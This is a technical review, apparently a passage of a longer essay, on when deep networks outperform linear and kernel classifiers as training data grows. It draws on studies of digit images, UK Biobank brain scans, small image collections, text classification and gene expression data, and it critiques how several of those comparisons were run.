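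More digits did little for the linear classifiers. Logistic regression trained on all 60,000 images reached 91.3% accuracy, only 1.5 points more than with 8,000. The Gaussian kernel reached 96.8% and the convolutional network 99.0% with the same 60,000 images, so most of the linear classifier's remaining error was bias.

### The same classifiers on brain scans

The brain scans came from UK Biobank, a British health study of about 500,000 volunteers. At the time, 9,300 of them had both a structural scan, which shows the brain's anatomy, and a functional scan, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of activity. To make the task resemble the digits, Schulz and colleagues divided people into ten classes by sex and five age bands, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The inputs were either 164 summaries of the structural scan, such as brain region volumes, or 1,485 connection strengths between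 brain networks from the functional scan.

On the brain scans, the three families had similar accuracy at every sample size. With 8,000 people and the structural summaries, linear discriminant analysis was 38.3% accurate and the best kernel method 37.6%. Here n/d was 49, about ten times the ratio at which kernel methods began to do better on clothing. For the functional scans, n/d was 5.4, and the curves were again almost identical.

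None of the methods had levelled off either. Logistic regression on the structural summaries gained about 1.7 points per doubling of the training set, both from 100 to 1,000 people and from 1,000 to 8,000. On digits, its gain per doubling fell from 4.4 points to 1.2 over the same ranges. A linear classifier that is still improving at a steady rate is not yet limited by its bias, which leaves less room for a more flexible method to overtake it.

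To see whether the result would hold, the team predicted sex alone, age alone, a score for reasoning ability, household income and household size. They also tried random forests and boosted trees, and compressed about 70,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of grey matter into 784 numbers in three ways. None of these changes produced a clear gap in performance between the model families. The team also tested the convolutional networks on three single slices through the middle of the brain. The networks scored 34.7% to 36.5%, about one percentage point below logistic regression on each slice.

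Faulty nonlinear methods can't explain the tie, because the same kernel and deep models clearly beat linear ones at using 82 physical properties to predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. The convolutional networks also beat linear models at detecting cancer in tissue images.

### How noise straightens a boundary

Schulz and colleagues suspected that measurement noise made the brain scans behave differently from the digits. A brain scan picks up heat in the scanner's electronics, breathing and other influences unrelated to the person's age or sex, whereas a digit image contains little noise. To test this, they described each digit by its position along the eight directions in which the digits vary most, added Gaussian noise to those eight numbers, and retrained the linear and kernel classifiers. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.5 to 5, the kernel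 methods' lead shrank to nothing. The digit learning curves also stopped levelling off, which matched the brain-scan curves.

A two-dimensional picture in the same study illustrates the cause. The points of one class come from two round clouds and those of the other from three. The ideal boundary between the classes is a U-shaped curve when the clouds are tight, but it is nearly straight when their standard deviation exceeds 2.

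Suppose a test measures one hormone, and half the people tested are healthy, with a true level of 0 on some scale. Of the sick, 80% have a true level of 3 and 20% have a true level of −3. The ideal rule has two cut-offs, one above zero and one below, but a linear rule has only one, so it misses the sick people with low levels.

| Standard deviation of the measurement noise | Error with one cut-off | Error with two cut-offs |
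|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 30.1% | 28.0% |
| 5 | 42.5% | 42.4% |

With the strongest noise, the ideal lower cut-off moves to about −14, where there is almost nobody to classify, and the second cut-off becomes useless.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. For round clouds with a standard deviation σ much larger than the distances between them, the logarithm of the odds between two classes has a linear part of size about 1/σ and a quadratic part of size about 1/σ², so the quadratic part shrinks faster as noise increases. The linear part comes from the difference between the class averages. If the averages coincide, as in the XOR clusters, there is no linear part and noise cannot produce a tie.

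In this example the best possible rule is itself almost linear, so no number of examples would let a network outperform a linear classifier. A milder possibility is that the nonlinear part of the rule remains despite the noise but is too weak to learn from 8,000 people. Schulz and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. They said it was also possible that their kernels and networks were badly matched to the kind of nonlinearity in brain scans.

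Noise in each person's measurements also limits how much adding people improves predictions. *Comparing and scaling fMRI features for brain-behavior prediction* (2025) varied the number of people and the time each spent in the scanner, using kernel methods and the elastic net, a linear model that combines the lasso and ridge penalties. When the scans were short, adding people eventually stopped improving predictions of cognitive ability and sex, though predictions of age kept improving. The best results needed both the most people and the longest scans.

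### Networks that see the whole scan

For structural scans, noise turned out to be at most part of the explanation. Nearly all of the 2020 comparisons used summaries, compressed voxels or single slices, which may have removed the information a deep model could have used.

Peng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, trained a convolutional network on whole three-dimensional scans of 4.9 million voxels. They were responding in part to an early version of the study by Schulz and colleagues, and objected that deep learning is a large family of techniques, some of them much better suited to brain scans than others. Their own network has about 3 million weights, few by the standards of image recognition. A commonly used alternative, the three-dimensional ResNet-50, has 46 million. They compared both with an elastic net at predicting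 sex:

| Training scans | Elastic net | ResNet-50 | Small 3D network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.0% | 86.2% | 90.7% |
| 1,036 | 86.2% | 95.1% | 97.7% |
| 4,662 | 87.8% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| 9,841 | 88.4% | 98.4% | 99.5% |

The network was far ahead, by 8 points even at 100 scans, but the elastic net was given only hand-made summaries of each scan. Its accuracy hardly rose after the first thousand people, which suggests that the summaries held little more useful information.

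During the review of their article, Schulz and colleagues trained the same small network on 8,000 of their own scans and compared it with ridge-penalised logistic regression on 1,024 principal components, the directions in which the scans vary most. The network was right 98.9% of the time and the linear classifier 98.0%, or about 7 mistakes against 13 on a test set of 650 people, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The linear classifier closed most of the gap in the table when given richer inputs. Some of the improvement may have come from preprocessing, since Peng and colleagues scaled every head to the same size, which removes an easy clue to sex.

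Age prediction is a better test, because Peng and colleagues also gave the elastic net the voxels, compressed to at most 5,000 principal components. The network still had the lower error at all training sizes from 50 to 12,949 scans. Each doubling of the training set cut the error by 0.3 to 0.4 years for both the linear and deep models, so their curves ran roughly parallel.

The network's lead depended on careful training. With 2,072 scans and no regularisation, its predictions were off by 3.67 years on average. Three measures together cut the error to 2.82 years: shifting each scan by up to two voxels, mirroring half of them left to right, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Adding one fully connected layer of 64 units undid nearly all of that gain. Peng and colleagues cite a linear regression by another team with an error of 3.5 years on about 2,700 scans.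 Without the three measures, an analyst could easily have concluded that linear models do better at this size.

### The tie on age that came from a coding error

Schulz and colleagues had also compared the small three-dimensional network with a linear model at predicting age. They reported an R² of 0.61 for both, meaning that each model's predictions explained 61% of the variation in age.

The tie was a mistake, as Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, discovered when they examined the code. The standard formula is

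R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is a person's age, ŷ the predicted age and ȳ the average age. In the code that evaluated the network, the true and predicted ages had changed places. The denominator then measured the spread of the predictions, which is smaller than the spread of real ages because a model that is unsure guesses close to the average. Dividing by too small a number made R² too low. If the network's errors were unrelated to its predictions, a swapped value of 0.61 would correspond to a correct value of about 0.72. The average error in years would have exposed the problem, because it is the same in either order, but the article did not report it for this comparison. The error did not affect the accuracies for sex.

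Abrol and colleagues then repeated the main experiment with the ten classes of age and sex, using 12,314 people from UK Biobank. Their networks took whole maps of grey matter, with 2.1 million voxels each, while the linear and kernel classifiers took 784 numbers derived from the same maps. With 50 or 100 training scans there was no substantial difference. The networks were significantly ahead from 2,000 scans, which puts the crossover between 100 and 2,000. With 10,000 scans the networks reached 58.2% accuracy, and the best of the other methods, a support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel, reached 51.2%.

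The linear and kernel classifiers did about as well as the network when the team gave them the output of one of its last layers. The network's advantage therefore came from how it represented the scan, and a linear rule was enough for the final classification.

The margin of 7 points is hard to interpret because even the simpler classifiers did considerably better than those of Schulz and colleagues at the same training sizes. Abrol and colleagues suggest several causes, including preprocessing and a higher limit on training steps, but did not test them. Such changes may matter as much as the choice between a linear and a deep model.

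The other problem is the compression to 784 numbers. A ridge penalty makes it unnecessary, although Abrol and colleagues treat it as indispensable for linear and kernel methods. Ridge regression needs only the n × n table of dot products between scans, whose size doesn't depend on the number of voxels and is manageable for 10,000 scans. Nobody in this exchange reported ridge regression on all 2.1 million voxels, which would have been the natural linear comparison for a network that takes all of them as input.

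On sex alone, Abrol and colleagues' networks scored 98.3%, and the best other method, linear discriminant analysis, scored 97.5%. Schulz and colleagues had found the same gap of 0.9 points, but here it was highly statistically significant. The p-value overstates the evidence because the 20 test sets overlap. Still, two teams with different pipelines found the same small advantage for networks.

### Other comparisons on brain data

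Deep models also won a 2019 competition to predict age from brain scans. Entrants trained on 2,640 scans of people aged 17 to 90 and were ranked on a separate set. The winning entry, by Peng and colleagues, averaged several networks and had an error of 2.90 years. *Brain-Age Prediction Using Shallow Machine Learning* (Da Costa, Dafflon and Pinaya, 2020) describes an entry without deep learning that finished in the top ten with an error of 3.76 years.

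Their article also shows that the choice of baseline matters. Support vector regression on grey matter was off by 5.0 years, but linear regression on principal components of the same data was off by 13.6, roughly the error from guessing the average age for everybody. The linear regression apparently had no penalty, and they kept enough components to retain 95% of the variance. If the number of components was close to the number of scans, the regression was near the error peak at n = d.

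By 2025 the case for networks on structural scans was fairly settled. In *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?*, Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues (2025), including the lead author of the 2020 study, wrote that convolutional networks had given the most accurate age predictions so far. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer, which makes weaker assumptions about images and so usually needs more data, on 27,538 scans. The errors were 2.66 and 2.67 years. They expect this transformer to become the more accurate of the two with more scans, in which case the crossover in question would be between two deep models instead of a linear and a deep one.

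Bourached, Bonkhoff and colleagues (2024) found that the learning curves of a linear and a deep model do cross in *Scaling behaviours of deep learning and linear algorithms*. The models predicted stroke severity from the location of the damage in 1,430 patients. The researchers compressed maps of about 900,000 voxels into 504 principal components and trained a ridge-penalised linear model and an eight-layer network on them, trying the same 49 combinations of settings for each.

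| Patients | n/d | R², linear | R², network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.279 | 0.250 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 0.292 | 0.296 |
| 900 | 1.8 | 0.316 | 0.337 |

These are averages over 500 random splits, and the differences at 100 and 900 patients are clearly larger than the uncertainty of the averages. But all the splits reuse the same 1,430 patients, so the crossover could move with a new group of patients. The network's advantage at 900 patients is also modest, about 2% of the variation in severity.

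*TC2-Res* (2026), which classifies athletes from their brain scans, describes a similar pattern in earlier work on small groups, where strong linear or kernel methods often match or beat flexible deep models. Results at a single sample size are harder to use. In *From surface to depth* (2026), for example, a network predicted activity in a deep brain region from scalp electrical recordings with a correlation of 0.32, against 0.21 for a linear baseline.

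### The decay of signal strength

In *How Much Data is Enough?* (2026), the brain-imaging researcher Paul Thompson proposes that the curves cross at a point determined by how fast the signal weakens from the strongest direction of variation in the data to the weaker ones. He calls the result the zeta law.

The derivation concerns linear discriminant analysis with two classes, sick and healthy, that are Gaussian with the same correlations. Number the directions of variation k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting with the one that has the largest variance. Let αₖ be the difference between the class averages along direction k and λₖ the variance there. The squared separation of the classes is then

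Δ² = Σₖ αₖ²/λₖ,

and the probability that a random patient scores higher than a random healthy person, known as the AUC, is Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Thompson assumes that the terms of the sum shrink in proportion to k^(−β), so a large β means a few directions carry most of the signal. He also assumes that only the first K directions are usable with n examples. To find K, he notes that the error in the estimated correlations shrinks as 1/√n, and that a direction is identifiable only if its variance differs from its neighbours' by more than this error. If the variances fall as k^(−γ), the gaps between neighbours fall as k^(−(γ+1)), so K grows in proportion to n^(1/(2(γ+1))). The law takes its name from the Riemann zeta function, which is the sum of k^(−β) over all k.

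In his worked example, which fits γ = 1, 10 directions are usable with 10,000 people and 18 with 100,000. If β = 0.5, the tenfold increase raises the AUC from 0.943 to 0.971. If β = 2, the AUC rises only from 0.811 to 0.814, because the first few directions already contain nearly all the signal.

The learning curves on brain scans are compatible with this part. When β is near 1, the sum grows with the logarithm of n, which resembles the steady gain per doubling that Schulz and colleagues measured. The match is loose because they measured accuracy over ten classes, not Δ².

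The derivation is rough as theory, though. It simplifies by counting each direction fully or not at all, and a classifier can work without identifying individual directions. In the two-cluster model with uncorrelated noise, every direction has the same noise variance, so there are no gaps between neighbours and the formula would allow no usable directions. Yet the plain average of the examples misclassified only 3.7% of new patients when trained on 10,000. The article is also inconsistent about K. In some passages it grows as n^(1/β), which for β = 2 gives 100 directions at 10,000 people instead of 10.

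Thompson does not derive the crossover. In a schematic figure, the best model changes from linear discriminant analysis to the elastic net, then to a network that compresses its inputs, and finally to a model trained on images and text together. He argues that better models concentrate the signal in fewer directions and so raise β, but he leaves the tests to future work. To calculate a crossover, he would also need to know how many examples a network requires to learn to do this, which the formulas don't include.

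More basically, the decay of the signal can't alone determine whether a linear or deep classifier wins, because the formula for Δ² uses only the class averages and the correlations between inputs. Gaussian classes with a flat ideal boundary can therefore have the same β and γ as data whose informative input takes separate values that alternate between the classes. On the second kind of data, a nonlinear rule eventually wins easily.

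The network of Abrol and colleagues shows the practical difficulty. We can say in hindsight that it raised β by learning a better description of the scan, but we know that β only after training the network, when we also know its accuracy.

### A crossover far below d²

Under the d² rule, a nonlinear model with 784 unstructured inputs would start to outperform a linear one at about 615,000 examples. Kernel methods moved ahead at about 1,000 examples on digits and about 4,000 on clothing.

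The rule assumes inputs that vary equally in all 784 directions, but the pixels of the digits are strongly correlated. Schulz and colleagues searched for the version of the digits with the largest gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers, and it had just eight directions. A linear rule can use only those eight inputs, while a curved one can also use their 36 squares and pairwise products and 120 cubic terms, which 1,000 images are plenty to estimate. All 784 pixels would give 307,720 squares and pairwise products.

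The images are also much more alike than random points. In 784 unstructured dimensions, the squared correlation between two unrelated inputs is only about 0.001. If two images of a 7 had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the squared correlation would be 0.25. A kernel method could then learn a lot about one image from the other, including the nonlinear parts of the rule.

The mismatch is greater still for whole brain scans. The square of 2.1 million voxels is about 4.5 trillion, but the networks of Abrol and colleagues were ahead with 2,000 people, an n/d of about 0.001. Much of the voxel count is an artefact of resolution. Abrol and colleagues had smoothed the maps over about 10 millimetres, and a cube 10 millimetres wide contains roughly 300 voxels of 1.5 millimetres, all with similar values. That leaves perhaps 7,000 separate measurements per scan, and these are correlated because brains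 share the same anatomy.

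## Can a deep network learn from a few hundred examples?

Codementor's *When not to use deep learning* (2017) recounts a public disagreement that year between the biostatistician Jeff Leek and the medical informatics researcher Andrew Beam about whether deep learning works on small data sets. Leek trained classifiers to tell zeros from ones using about 80 MNIST images. A linear rule on the ten most informative pixels did better than a simple deep network, and he argued that linear models with few weights are the better choice when data are scarce. Beam replied that a properly trained network beats the linear rule even with very few images. He published his code as *deep_learning_works* to accompany the post "You can probably use deep learning even if your data isn't that big".

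Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart because a one usually has ink at the centre of the image and a zero doesn't, so a few pixels carry most of the information. Choosing ten pixels also raised n/d from 0.1 to 8. Leek's linear rule therefore had a helpful prior that the network lacked, the assumption that few pixels matter.

Training length is easy to get wrong on small samples. A network typically updates its weights once per batch of examples. With batches of 32, ten passes through 80 images make 30 updates, while ten passes through all 60,000 MNIST images make 18,750. After 30 updates a network may still be close to its random starting weights, in which case a low score is due more to the short training than to the shortage of images.

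Michael Nielsen, who wrote an online textbook on neural networks, showed in informal notes how much architecture and regularisation matter. He trained classifiers on 1, 5 or 10 images of each of the ten digits, or on 50,000 images in total, and measured their accuracy on 10,000 others. For the last column, he added copies of the training images shifted by one pixel.

| Training images | Linear classifier | Fully connected network | Convolutional network with dropout | Same, with shifted copies |
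|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.9% | 42.0% | 56.9% | 55.3% |
| 50 | 69.4% | 69.5% | 76.7% | 84.4% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 75.3% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| 50,000 | 94.8% | 97.0% | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With 100 images (n/d = 0.13), the fully connected network and the linear classifier were 0.2 points apart, and the convolutional network was 11 points ahead of both. With one image per digit, it was 15 points ahead. A deep network can learn a good deal from 100 images, but on these data one without convolution or dropout did no better than a linear classifier.

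Nielsen warned that he had put little effort into the simpler methods, and he drew only one random set of images at each sample size. Schulz and colleagues' logistic regression scored 71.6% with 100 digits, 3.5 points below Nielsen's linear classifier, which gives some idea of how much such results depend on the sample and the settings. Nielsen also gave the shifted copies to the network but not to the linear classifier, which could have used them too.

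### What convolution adds

Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, built MNIST-1D, a data set that separates the benefit of a curved boundary from the benefit of convolution. Each example is a sequence of 40 numbers that contains a shape resembling a digit. Greydanus moved each shape to a random position, resized it, and added noise and a slope. There are 4,000 training examples, so n/d is 100.

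| Order of the 40 positions | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 68% | 94% | 96% |
| Shuffled | 32% | 68% | 56% | about 30% |

The linear classifier does badly because the shape can appear in many places, like the blips in the heart recordings. More examples would help it little, because most of its error at this n/d is bias. The fully connected network gained 36 points by learning a nonlinear boundary, and convolution added another 26.

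For the second row, Greydanus shuffled the positions in the same way in every example. The linear and fully connected models did as well as before, while the convolutional network lost 38 points and fell behind the fully connected one.

Comparing a convolutional network with a linear classifier on raw pixels tests both whether the boundary is curved and whether it helps to know which pixels are neighbours. Including a fully connected network is an easy way to separate the two questions. The accuracy gaps on MNIST-1D are unusually large because Greydanus designed the dataset to distinguish between the models. On ordinary MNIST, logistic regression reached 94% and both networks more than 99%.

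Greydanus also tested pooling, in which a network keeps only a summary of neighbouring responses, such as the largest. Pooling helped when training examples were few and made little difference when they were plentiful. This is the expected effect of a prior, because a network can learn much of the same information from a large sample.

### More weights than examples

An old rule from linear models is that a model should have no more weights than training examples. Pierre Baldi constructs deep models that break this rule, some with only one training example. For instance, the model y = w₁w₂w₃x has three weights, but its predictions depend only on their product, which one example is enough to determine. Infinitely many sets of weights fit that example, and they all make the same predictions.

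Real networks are more complicated, so the effect of size has to be tested by experiment. In *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data*, Linse and Martinetz (2022) trained three convolutional networks on photographs of birds, aircraft, flowers and cars. Each collection had 100 to 200 classes, with no more than about 67 images per class. The networks were ResNet-18 (11 million weights), ResNet-101 (43 million) and VGG19 (140 million). Linse and Martinetz used no dropout, weight penalty or altered copies of the images, and every network fitted its training images perfectly. They averaged the results of five runs and compared them with support vector machines that other teams had trained on hand-made image features.

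| Photographs | Images per class | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG19 | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 30 | 22.7% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Aircraft | 67 | 49.9% | 58.9% | 68.8% | 48.7% |
| Flowers | 10 | 37.2% | 40.5% | 37.0% | 43.0% |
| Cars | about 42 | 20.3% | 24.3% | 16.1% | 69.5% |

Each image has 150,528 inputs, so n/d was below 0.06 throughout, but the networks still learned. Linse and Martinetz conclude that the two larger networks consistently beat the smallest, ResNet-18. Their figures support this for ResNet-101, apart from one near-tie on a fifth collection, but not for VGG19, which scored below ResNet-18 on flowers and cars at both training sizes they tried. The number of weights was a poor guide to the ranking of the three networks, which depended on the collection and barely changed with the number of images.

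The older method in the last column scored 45 points higher than the best network on cars. On a fifth collection, Caltech101, a support vector machine scored 59% with 15 images per class, while the best network scored 54% with 20. VGG19 reached 71% when trained on four-fifths of the whole collection. These scores come from separate publications, which may have prepared the images differently, but that alone probably doesn't explain a 45-point gap. Hand-made features contain expert knowledge about edges, textures and colours, which a network starting from random weights has to learn from the training images.

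In a simpler test, VGG19, a network with 140 million weights, learned to tell aeroplanes from motorbikes with about 95% accuracy from 20 photographs of each. Linse and Martinetz did not train a linear classifier on the same 40 images, so the test can't show that such a network is a good choice.

### Do rankings change with sample size?

*A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data* (Brigato and Iocchi, 2020) found that rankings did change. It compared plain convolutional networks with four convolutional layers to the 20-layer ResNet-20 on samples of the CIFAR-10 photographs (ten classes, d = 3,072), averaging ten runs at each sample size. The table shows the largest plain network, which used dropout. Augmentation means training on randomly shifted and mirrored versions of the images.

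| Training images | Plain network | ResNet-20 | Plain network, augmentation | ResNet-20, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.9% | 23.3% | 32.5% | 26.6% |
| 400 | 42.5% | 31.9% | 45.5% | 38.5% |
| 1,600 | 53.9% | 44.7% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| 6,400 | 64.8% | 62.3% | 73.0% | 79.4% |
| 12,800 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 77.2% | 84.8% |

The curves crossed between 6,400 and 12,800 images without augmentation and at about 1,600 with it. This routine training choice moved the crossover by a factor of four or more, so it is risky to quote a single training-set size at which deeper networks start to win.

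Brigato and Iocchi describe the result as a success for low-complexity networks, but complexity here cannot mean the number of weights. The plain network in the table has 398,000 weights, more than ResNet-20's 273,000. The largest plain network also beat the smallest, which has 27,000 weights, at every training-set size.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Brigato and Iocchi tried three dropout rates on the plain networks but did not try dropout on ResNet-20. When neither network uses dropout, ResNet-20 is already ahead at 6,400 images. They also recorded the highest test accuracy each network reached during training, which inflates all the scores because choosing that point requires the test labels.

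Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, came to the opposite conclusion in a larger experiment. They trained many architectures on MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes), with training sets ranging from a few images per class to the full data. They found no two architectures whose learning curves crossed by more than the variation between runs. Widening a ResNet-101 to 16 times its usual number of weights did not hurt its performance, even with about 2.3 images per class.

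Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Bornschein and colleagues chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, separately for every architecture and training size. They also made as many updates on a small sample as on the full data set. On ImageNet they made 250,000 updates with 256 images each, so a sample of 2,300 images went through the network about 28,000 times. Brigato and Iocchi used the same initial learning rate for ResNet-20 at all training sizes. They made about 1,600 updates when training on 100 images and 20,000 when training on 12,800, but they did check that the training loss had levelled off.

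Bornschein and colleagues also limit their claim to networks so large that doubling their size brings no noticeable gain, and the networks in the table above may be too small to qualify. They leave out logistic regression because its bias remains however many examples it gets. Rankings among large networks can therefore be stable even if a linear classifier and a deep one swap ranks as the number of examples grows.

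Some later evidence doesn't fit even the narrower claim. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 swapped rank on tissue images between 24 and 240 examples. *LC-SLab* (2025) compares networks that classify land cover in satellite images, using smaller and smaller portions of a data set. A plain fully connected network was the least accurate on the larger portions, but on the smallest, a sixteenth of the data, it beat UNet and UNet++, two networks designed for images.

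### Why large networks don't collapse

A deep network can fit every label in a small, noisy sample, including the wrong ones, and often still predict well on new data. Olson, Wyner and Berk offer an explanation in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*. They trained a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units on 400 points in a square. Points inside a small circle were always labelled +1, and points outside were labelled +1 with probability 15% and −1 otherwise. The network fit all 400 labels and still classified about 85% of new points correctly. The best possible rule gets 86% right, and the best linear rule, which answers −1 everywhere, gets 79%.

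Olson and colleagues then split the network's output into a sum of eight smaller networks. Each also fitted all 400 labels but classified only 79% to 82% of new points correctly. Their mistakes differed enough that many canceled in the sum. A random forest works the same way, by averaging many decision trees that each overfit differently.

They also trained the ten-layer network on 116 small tables with a median of 601 examples, without adjusting its settings to any of them. On average it came within 2.4 points of a random forest, or 1.5 points with dropout. They did not include a linear classifier, so the experiment shows that large networks are usable on small tables but not whether they do better than a linear model.

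### Weak opponents and lucky samples

Many small-sample results compare a new method with a single rival, and the outcome depends on who picked that rival. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019) tested a kernel method that behaves like an infinitely wide, lazily trained convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, it beat the deep network ResNet-34 at every sample size from 10 to 640 images. With 320 images, the kernel method scored 36.6% and ResNet-34 scored 33.2%. With 1,280 images, ResNet-34 was just ahead, 49.1% to 48.9%.

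Brigato and Iocchi repeated the test with their plain convolutional network, and it beat the kernel at every size, typically by 3 to 5 points. The apparent crossover between a kernel and a deep model reflected the kernel's performance against one deep network that was badly suited to tiny samples.

With 80 images, the kernel beat ResNet-34 by 2.2 points on average, but each method's score varied by almost 2 points from one random sample to the next. If the scores vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, running each method once would give the wrong ranking about one time in five with 80 images and two times in five with 10.

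Following up on Beam's post, *Using ANNs on small data* (Berggren, 2017) compared a neural network with boosted trees. The network, which used dropout, classified all 50 test flowers in a classic data set correctly, and the trees missed three. Berggren warned that another random seed might have put the trees ahead. If two equally good methods disagree on three flowers, one of them will get all three right a quarter of the time. On the three larger or harder data sets he tried, the trees did better on two and the network on one, always by less than two points.

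Unequal tuning can be harder to spot than a small test set because a paper may mention it in only one sentence. Buckman, in *Deep Learning Is Better Than Linear Regression*, predicts a number from 256 inputs and reports that a small network beats every linear model at all training sizes. He first showed that a ridge penalty noticeably improved the plain linear model at 1,000 examples, but he used linear models without a penalty for the rest of the comparison. One of these had 33,152 inputs, including all squares and pairwise products, so its n/d at 1,000 examples was 0.03. A tuned penalty would probably have helped that model most on the smallest training sets, which are the ones that matter for learning from scarce data.

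Networks can also do poorly on small datasets because of how they are trained. Bain, Rashidi and Chrastil (2026), in *Pairwise Learning Increases Data Efficiency in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to compare pairs of images instead of classifying one image at a time. On STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, this raised accuracy by up to 5.2% over an otherwise identical network when both had 500 to 2,000 labelled examples. A sample of 500 images contains 124,750 pairs, so the same labels provide many more comparisons to train on. The gain is as large as many of the gaps between architectures, so a network that loses to a linear classifier by 3 points under ordinary training might win under a better procedure.

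### Where curves do cross

The best-known controlled study of crossing learning curves predates modern deep learning. *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) compared logistic regression with decision trees on 36 data sets at increasing training-set sizes. Logistic regression tended to win on small training sets and trees on large ones. The better method often changed within a single data set as the training set grew, so the usual practice of comparing methods at one size could have favored either one.

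A tree divides the examples at each split, so its later splits rest on few of them. This makes it flexible, but it uses data inefficiently. Perlich and colleagues also found that they could largely predict which method would win in the end from how well the classes could be told apart. Trees did better where the signal was strong, and logistic regression where noise dominated. When Schulz and colleagues added noise to the digits, the kernel methods likewise lost their lead.

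The textbook chapter *Deep Learning* extends this advice to networks and adds that simpler methods also catch up as the number of inputs falls. The second claim does not follow from n/d, because with a fixed number of examples, fewer inputs mean a higher n/d, which makes a curved boundary easier to learn. The claim may still be true in practice, because data with very few inputs rarely have the spatial layout that convolution uses.

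Linear classifiers stay competitive with deep networks up to much larger training sets on text than on images. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, compared networks with logistic regression on counts of the 500,000 most common phrases of up to five words. On 120,000 news articles (n/d = 0.24), logistic regression beat all the networks. On 3.6 million product reviews (n/d = 7.2), the best character-level network made about a third fewer mistakes than logistic regression. Zhang and colleagues concluded that phrase counts remain strong up to several hundred thousand examples and that character-level networks start to win only with millions.

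These data sets don't form a learning curve because some tested sorting by topic and others tested judging opinion. The inputs also favoured the linear model this time. Its phrase counts were built from whole words, while a network that reads single characters has to learn how letters form words. One word such as "goalkeeper" can nearly identify an article's topic, but no single pixel reveals as much about a photograph.

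A linear classifier with better inputs also shrank the network's lead on the reviews. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that learns a short list of numbers for each word and word pair, averages these lists over a review, and applies a linear classifier to the average. The result is still a weighted sum of word and word-pair frequencies. Even with 3.6 million training examples, this model classified 94.6% of the reviews correctly, compared with 94.5% for the character-level network. A much deeper character-level network was about one percentage point better.

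## Gene expression and genotype data

Biology produces some of the widest tables in common use. In a gene expression table, each row is a tissue sample, each column is a gene, and each entry is that gene's share of the RNA in the sample. A study of one disease usually has a few dozen to a thousand samples and 20,000 to 60,000 genes, so n/d ranges from about 0.0005 to 0.05.

In a genotype table, each row is a person and each column is a variant, a place in the genome where people often differ by one letter of DNA. Each entry is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of the rarer letter that the person carries. A table in *Univariate-guided sparse regression for Biobank-scale high-dimensional omics data* covers 336,442 people from UK Biobank and 1,080,968 variants, so n/d is 0.31.

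Gene expression and genotype data both have a lower effective dimension than their number of columns, because genes that work together have correlated expression levels and neighbouring variants are inherited in blocks.

### Predicting disease from gene expression

Smith, Walsh and colleagues (2020), in *Standard machine learning approaches outperform deep representation learning on phenotype prediction*, compared three methods on 24 classification tasks, such as telling early tumours from late ones. The tasks had 20 to 1,134 samples and up to 57,992 genes. The methods were ridge-penalised logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours, which gives a new sample the most common label among the most similar training samples. They used nested cross-validation, choosing settings in the inner round and measuring performance in the outer round on samples not used to choose them. Random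 forests did best on 13 tasks, logistic regression on nine and nearest neighbours on two. But logistic regression was more consistent and had the better average, so Smith and colleagues recommend it as the default.

Smith and colleagues trained networks on about 37,000 unlabelled samples to compress each one into 512 numbers, then gave those numbers to the same three classifiers. The predictions were worse than with the genes themselves, which is evidence against using deep networks in this way. Despite the title, the main experiments did not include a deep classifier trained directly on each task's genes, so they leave open how a network trained on the labels would do.

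The number of genes hardly mattered for classification. Classifiers using only the 1,530 genes that control other genes performed about as well as those using all 57,992, although n/d was 38 times as high with the smaller set. With so many correlated columns and a tuned ridge penalty, the extra genes evidently did little harm.

Hanczar, Bourgeais and Zehraoui (2022), in *Assessment of deep learning and transfer learning for cancer prediction*, did train networks directly, and at several sample sizes. Their larger data set had 54,675 genes and 16,709 samples, some from patients and some from cell lines grown in laboratories. The task was to tell cancer from healthy tissue. With fewer than 300 training samples, the network was worse than the other methods. Between 300 and 3,000 it matched them, and above 3,000 it moved ahead. With all 13,000 training samples, the results on the 3,709 test samples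 were:

| Method | Accuracy | Test errors (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 96.2% | 142 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 94.8% | 195 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 93.8% | 230 |
| Lasso | 93.8% | 230 |
| Random forest | 93.8% | 231 |

The network began to outperform the linear classifier at an n/d of about 0.05, so the crossover came at far fewer than d² examples, as it did for the digits and brain scans.

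The training set size at which the crossover occurs is less certain. Hanczar and colleagues tried more than 10,000 random combinations of network settings on the full training set, and the best ones used no dropout and no weight penalty. Such settings suit 13,000 samples better than 100, so tuning may partly explain the network's poor results on small training sets.

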